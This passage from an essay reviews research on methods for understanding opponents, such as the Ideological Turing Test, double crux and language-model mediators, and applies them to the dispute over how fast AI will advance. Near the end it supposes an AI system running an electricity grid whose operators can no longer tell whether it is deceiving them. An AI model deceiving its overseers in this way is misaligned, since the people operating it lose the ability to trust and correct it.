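People who identified strongly with a party imitated the other party as well as moderates did. This is direct evidence against the idea that commitment makes a rival view hard to understand, at least when everyone hears about that view constantly. Arguments about AI are less widely known, and few people outside the field could write 100 words on why automated research would or would not need feedback from the real world.

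The readers' failure also shows how easy the impostors' task was. One of Mastroianni and colleagues' statistical models identified about 70% of the statements correctly, so the fakes differed from the real ones in ways that readers missed. Longer statements or a chance to ask questions might have exposed more impostors, but might also have made genuine believers sound suspicious.

Yeomans (2022), in *The straw man effect*, found less encouraging results. He paid Americans to describe the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare, the 2010 health-care law, and used language-processing software to compare genuine arguments with opponents' imitations. Partisans had limited success both in imitating opponents and in spotting imitations. Politically sophisticated people described their own side's arguments better, but not the other side's. Health policy may be harder to imitate than party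 loyalty, and software may detect differences that people miss, as it did for Mastroianni and colleagues.

The imitations in Yeomans's study were generally less extreme than the genuine arguments, although surveys usually find that people think their opponents are more extreme than they are. Both findings could be true, because people asked to guess what most opponents think may picture the most alarming ones, while people asked to write a convincing argument may choose the one they find least objectionable. That argument would be a steelman, but an opponent might reject it as too mild.

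Researchers have also used the test as a treatment. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) assigned 203 people to defend their own side or the opposite one, in a debate or in writing. They tested whether arguing the opponent's case reduces hostility, which is a different question from whether it teaches people what opponents believe.

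Nobody seems to have published an Ideological Turing Test on views of AI. A good one would ask supporters of both views, and people with no settled view, to write about 500 words as a member of each camp. Real members of each camp would judge the entries written as their side, mixed with genuine statements, and could send each writer a few questions. If committed writers fooled fewer judges than equally knowledgeable writers with no settled view, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about commitment. The organisers would have to supervise the writing, because anyone can now use a language model to produce a passable page. They might also replace technical terms with plain words, because jargon can make an impostor sound informed, and Bensinger cares about whether people can describe an opponent's beliefs and reasoning.

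### Double crux

In double crux, two people look for a smaller question whose answer would change one or the other's mind about their main dispute. The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, developed the method. Each person lists their cruxes, which are claims that would change their mind about the main dispute if they turned out to be false. The two compare lists until they find a claim that matters to both and that they disagree about, then argue about it or look for a way to check it. If they can't settle it, they search for the cruxes of that new question. The method should bring out implicit premises and keep people from arguing at length about a point that neither view depends on.

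The joint statement by the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor contains something like a double crux: whether companies will build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. But that question is so close to the main dispute that identifying it helps them only a little. They need to find at least one more basic question, perhaps whether automated research can produce strong AGI without feedback from the real world. One could start to check this by seeing whether systems that perform well in laboratories also perform well in workplaces they have never had data from.

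There seems to be no controlled trial of double crux. The closest evidence comes from the 2023 forecasters, for whom resolving the best crux would have left most of a typical pair's disagreement. This counts against the hope that a single well-chosen question will settle the dispute. It is weaker evidence on whether the method improves understanding, because two people who find that no single question explains their disagreement may still have learned a great deal about how each other's beliefs fit together.

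Finding a crux also requires people to say honestly what would change their minds, which is risky in public. If a forecaster names a crux and the result contradicts her view, opponents can hold it against her. People may therefore search for cruxes more openly in private.

### Considering the opposite

The psychologists who ran the 1979 death penalty experiment later looked for a remedy. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston again gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with conflicting results. They told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The instruction to be unbiased made no real difference, but considering the opposite removed both the biased ratings and the polarisation.

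Telling people to be objective does little if they think they already are. Asking whether they would have judged the evidence the same way if it had pointed the other way gives them something specific to check. A supporter of the normal-technology view who reads that few doctors use AI for diagnosis could ask whether she would have trusted the survey if it had found that most do. A follower of *AI 2027* could ask whether he would have called a benchmark flawed if AI systems had done well on it.

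Considering the opposite has some limits. Participants reported how far their attitudes had moved, and Guess and Coppock later showed that such reports can be misleading. Participants may also have guessed from the instruction what the researchers hoped to see. A reader is sometimes right to judge the same research method differently depending on its result. The technique works best as a check on judgments about a study's method alone, such as whether its sample was large enough.

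It also doesn't directly help people understand an opponent. Someone can apply the same standards to both sides' studies and still not know why the other side thinks those studies matter.

### Explaining how a policy would work

People tend to think they understand how things work until someone asks them to explain. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked Americans to explain step by step how policies such as a carbon-trading system would produce their effects. Participants then rated their own understanding lower and gave more moderate opinions. Listing reasons for their opinions did not have the same moderating effect.

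Crawford and Ruscio (2021) replicated only part of this result. In preregistered studies with 306, 405 and 343 participants, people again said they understood the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their opinions did not become more moderate. Explaining a mechanism therefore probably makes people more aware of what they don't know without changing what they want.

In the debate over AI, one might ask a supporter of delaying superintelligence to explain how inspectors would detect a secret training run and what they would do about it. A supporter of the normal-technology view might explain how a company would keep a system's permissions restricted while competitors relaxed theirs. Both might find gaps in their explanations. The trials give little reason to expect either to change sides, but a person who has just noticed a gap in her own account may be more willing to ask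 how her opponents fill it. Neither research team measured whether participants understood the other side better, so this would be worth testing.

### Asking instead of imagining

People are often advised to put themselves in the other person's place, which should counter the curse of knowledge and false consensus. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) tested this advice in 25 experiments, reported in *Perspective Mistaking*. They asked people to adopt someone else's perspective before judging, for example, whether a smile was genuine or which activities their spouse would enjoy. Most people expected this to help, but it did not consistently improve accuracy and may have slightly reduced it.

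Participants who imagined another person's perspective relied less on their own opinions, but what they used instead was no more accurate. For example, a supporter of the superintelligence view who stops assuming that Narayanan and Kapoor share his premises may replace that assumption with a stereotype of the complacent academic.

In the last experiment, people who first talked to their partner about the partner's views became more accurate at predicting them, while those who only imagined the partner's perspective did not. Talking was the simplest method in these trials and produced the clearest gain in understanding. This is to be expected, since a partner can provide the answers in conversation. Imagining the other person's perspective did not help even couples, so it probably would not help two AI researchers who have never met.

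The result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's good experience of moderated conversations. But it doesn't show that opponents will answer questions as frankly as partners do, or that the person who asks will believe the answer. Someone who thinks the other side's stated reasons hide a financial motive may learn nothing from the conversation.

Asking can also hurt a person's reputation. Stafford's *The costs of being open-minded* describes experiments by Hussein and Wheeler (2024) in which American adults read about people who took concrete steps to learn about an opposing view. In most of the conditions tested, participants thought less of such people, even though people usually say they value open-mindedness. A safety researcher who spends a week with economists who doubt that superintelligence is near may therefore learn a lot but lose some standing among colleagues. If so, some people may stay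 ignorant of a rival view because their friends would think less of them for learning about it.

### Language models as mediators and summarisers

Language models can now do some of a moderator's work, such as summarising what each side has written, listing where the two conflict and drafting statements that both might accept. This could help with the curse of knowledge, because a model spelling out both arguments may include steps that their supporters leave unstated.

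The most relevant trial is *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, published by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues in June 2026. Two groups of psychologists disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a picture. One question was whether people overestimate it more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in the viewer's own community. The team used language models to extract each side's claims, identify the central disagreements and suggest experiments. They then refined the suggestions into two preregistered experiments that varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of participants' communities. People overestimated more when the group was also a minority in their own community. After seeing the results, the two sides moved closer together in their confidence in the main hypotheses.

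Mellers and colleagues did not compare their method with an adversarial collaboration that used no AI, so nobody can tell how much the models contributed. The camps converged after seeing new data, which might have had the same effect however the researchers had designed the experiments. Researchers could also test that dispute with pictures, but no experiment that two AI camps could run this year would show whether strong AGI will arrive in the next decade. The models might still help the two AI camps agree on what to measure, a step missing from the joint statement.

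Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built an earlier system that sought agreement without new data. They asked people in Britain for their opinions on political questions and trained a language model to draft statements that a whole group would endorse. Group members criticised the drafts and the model revised them. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups became less divided. But people can endorse the same sentence while understanding it differently. Both AI camps might approve the statement "people should stay in control of AI" because it is ambiguous, and that ambiguity has already caused them trouble.

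Summaries can also drop the conditions that limit a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared thousands of summaries of scientific texts by ten language models with the originals, and found that the models often turned limited findings into broader claims. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as those by human experts to contain such generalisations. Newer models may do better, but Alexander's mistake about persuasion was to drop Narayanan and Kapoor's condition about self-interest, and a summary that left it out would have led other readers into the same mistake before they saw the essay.

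Both sides could reduce the risk by correcting every summary before anyone debates it, as the signatories of the joint statement did with Carlini's draft. People may also distrust an AI mediator built by a company with an interest in the result. Mellers and colleagues suggest that an AI tool can act as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. Their suggestion is easier to accept in a dispute about faces than in one about whether governments should restrict the companies that make the tool.

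### Agreeing on conditions instead of forecasts

RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a proposal on AGI strategy in March 2026 that relies less on opponents understanding each other. Predd and colleagues name two conditions that people must meet to benefit from AI: an "ecosystem" in which humans live alongside AI and keep meaningful agency, and a global security architecture that keeps rivals stable enough for anyone to build that ecosystem. Each condition depends on the other, so a plan for only one would be incomplete.

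Starting from shared conditions could be useful to people who will never agree on dates, because supporters of either view can want stability between the United States and China and meaningful agency for humans. This proposal is an argument about strategy, not a trial, so it provides no evidence that opponents who start from these conditions understand each other better or change their minds.

It may also run into the problem that the two sides mean different things by the same words. Suppose an AI system runs a country's electricity grid, and officials can switch it off but can no longer follow its decisions. Someone who holds the normal-technology view might say that people still have meaningful agency because they decide what the system can access, while someone who holds the superintelligence view might say that people lost it when they could no longer tell whether the system was deceiving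 them. Negotiators would learn more from asking both sides about a case like this than from asking whether they support human agency.
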